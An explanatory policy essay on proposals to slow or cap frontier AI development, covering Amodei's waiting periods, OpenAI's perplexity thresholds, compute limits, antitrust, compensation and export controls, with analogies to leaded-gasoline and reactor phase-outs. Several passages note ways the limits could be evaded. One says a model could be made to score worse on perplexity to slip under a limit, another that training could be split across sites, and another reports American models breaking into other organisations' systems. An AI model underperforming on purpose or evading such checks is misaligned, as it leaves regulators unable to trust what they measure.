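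Later that day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

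OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposal is more specific.

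Amodei's proposal may still be too weak to achieve what he wants. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can catch up, and he hoped to gain a year or two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied his waiting periods to a forecasting model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on a speculative forecast, but the same reason for a short delay would apply under many other forecasts.

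### A timetable that runs the other way

A blog proposal from earlier in November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), comes closer to the stepwise lead limits. It suggests a legal wait that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency. The developer could keep training during the wait, so the initial 10-day wait would burden it relatively little.

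A gentle start helps a law pass, but the lead limits lasted because demand for lead shrank every year. By contrast, the AI industry would keep growing under a speed limit, and each new model would bring more customers and revenue. A company waiting 90 days in 2030 would probably have more to gain from repeal, and more money to lobby with, than one waiting 10 days in 2027.

AI developers under a speed limit would keep their staff, their computers and usually a model almost ready to use. Like the German and Belgian reactor operators before their closing dates, they would have what they needed to carry on, so a repeal could take effect within days.

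### Would the companies be writing their own rules?

Amodei's critics disagree about whether his plan is too strict or too lenient. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied to the essay that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Terry (2026) reports the opposite kind of doubt in National Review's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describing a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

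One accusation is that the leading companies want rules that keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this response to an earlier Amodei proposal in June. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made the accusation in November. He argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. He also objected that Amodei offers no safeguard against bad decisions by the regulator.

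The accusation fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk reports cost a small developer a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic. The waiting period, at least in Anthropic's version, burdens the leader more because it covers only models that advance the frontier. A company that was catching up could use its new model immediately while the leader waited. A fixed compute threshold would protect the leaders more by keeping their rivals behind them.

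The limit could hold even if its supporters acted out of self-interest, since DuPont and the large American refiners defended limits that helped their business. If Anthropic profited from AI regulation, it would have a reason to defend the rules for years. But it might defend the version that suited it, even if that version did little for safety.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that a company could satisfy a badly written law without becoming safer. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and a separate one that it treats as the real one. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

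When Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Yet Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But supporting the essay was easier than slowing down. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next one.

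The companies cannot safely solve this by agreeing among themselves to wait, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to withhold better products, even if the motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Companies may pause separately, as OpenAI did in September, or lobby together for a law that makes them all wait. But a company that pauses alone falls behind the others, so the companies that most want to slow down need the government to act.

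### A gram of lead and a unit of computation

A speed limit needs something to measure. The most detailed plan uses computation, and appears in a draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. *The Closing Window* summarises it. Governments would:

- prohibit training runs above a compute threshold;
- move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres;
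- track the production of new chips;
- restrict research that would make the threshold less effective;
- let other countries verify all of this.

People could still use existing models. Governments that wanted only to slow AI down would need most of the same oversight, because they would still have to know who was training which models.

The EPA could track lead through the few companies that made it, and regulators could track computation in a similar way because a small number of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, and that many are hard to hide. But refiners used lead up and had to keep buying it, whereas a chip can train one model after another. A regulator therefore has to find chips already sold, including any smuggled abroad.

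The bigger difference is that a limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. A gram of lead did the same damage in 1986 as in 1976, so a limit of 0.1 grams per gallon stayed equally strict from year to year. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a regulator trying to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to cut the computation threshold by a factor of 9 to 3,600 over two years.

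At some point the threshold would cover computers that ordinary businesses own. Developers could also get around it by spreading a training run across many small sites, or by using more computation for each answer from a finished model.

Improvements in refining made lead limits cheaper to obey, so the EPA had good reason to welcome them, whereas improvements in AI training weaken a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. They might have to track researchers and interview them regularly. That would be much more intrusive than anything the lead limits required, and it would be far less effective if AI models could do the research themselves.

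If a limit used OpenAI's perplexity measure, a regulator would not have to change it whenever algorithms improved, because the measure reflects what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. But a company knows its model's score only once training is under way, and perplexity may miss skills that a model gains in later training or by working longer on an answer. A company near the limit would also have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it was.

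Mistakes with AI would be harder to correct than they were with lead. Lead in the air eventually settled, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips can run a model that took thousands of chips to train. Even if a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, other governments might be unable to verify that every copy was gone. *The Closing Window* therefore proposes placing the limit on training and classes the development of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

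### Who would pay whom?

Germany paid €2.4 billion, roughly $3 billion at the time, to settle the claims of all its reactor operators. That sum would be negligible as compensation for AI companies. In the forum model of a two-year pause, the revenue lost in the first year alone is about $604 billion worldwide, some 200 times as much, though the lost profit would be smaller.

Governments might not owe AI companies similar compensation. The German operators were compensated mainly for electricity that the 2002 law had guaranteed them. No government has guaranteed AI companies the right to keep training larger models, and their data centres could still earn money from existing models. An American court would apply different property law, so the German ruling is only a rough guide.

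Cash compensation would also attract new claimants. If a government paid companies not to train frontier models, investors could set up more companies that planned to train them. Germany did not have this problem when it compensated reactor owners, because it had banned new reactors and so knew whom it had to pay.

The state could instead give each developer a yearly allowance of computation and let companies trade allowances. A developer that didn't need its allowance could sell it, and so would want the limit to continue, as refiners with spare lead credits did. But the richest companies would probably buy most of the allowances, which would concentrate frontier training even further. The allowances would also have to shrink as algorithms improved, and their owners might demand compensation.

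Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable to the people they harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety law. thezvi agrees but adds that liability alone is not enough. The asbestos lawsuits support both points, since they discouraged sales but came only after people had fallen ill. An AI disaster could easily cause more damage than any company could pay for, so the threat of lawsuits would deter companies less than it should.

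Payments between countries may be more useful than payments to companies. The draft agreement would ask countries with no frontier developers to register their chips and accept inspections. The treaty on CFCs also had to persuade poorer countries to join, and richer countries set up a fund to help them switch. Money, or guaranteed access to the permitted models, might persuade these governments to join at far less cost than buying out the leading AI companies.

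### If other countries continue

Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If a 60-day wait set them back the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, they would lose a third to two thirds of that lead. The actual loss may be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and could slow down when the Americans do.

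Amodei proposes slowing China too, by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, stopping Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills on export controls. The bills may have a good chance of passing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe support from both parties for stricter controls, after allegations that a major customer of the chip designer Nvidia had helped supply restricted chips to China.

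Export controls could give American companies time to be careful, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. A government that believes this has little reason to let American inspectors into its data centres, and the draft agreement cannot work without inspections.

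Rivalry with China also affects what Congress can do. InfoCom reports that President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but not the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

How much a country gains by limiting AI when others don't depends on which harm it wants to prevent. American limits on lead reduced the lead in Americans' blood whatever other countries did. Similarly, American models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and rules on testing and security could make that less likely. But a country that fears a catastrophe from superintelligence faces a problem more like ozone depletion, because a system built anywhere could threaten everyone. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept their present pace, the world would reach the same capabilities 6 to 12 months later,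 or somewhat later still if the Chinese companies had fewer models to learn from.

A smaller country would achieve less by restricting its own developers, unless it made something other countries needed. Only a few suppliers make the most advanced chip-making machines and memory. Their governments could probably slow AI more by controlling those exports than by regulating any domestic company that trains models.

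Countries that were late to phase out leaded gasoline did little to undermine the wider effort, because most of the harm fell on their own people, as in Algeria. But a country that joined an AI limit even one year late might already have released a model that nobody could withdraw.
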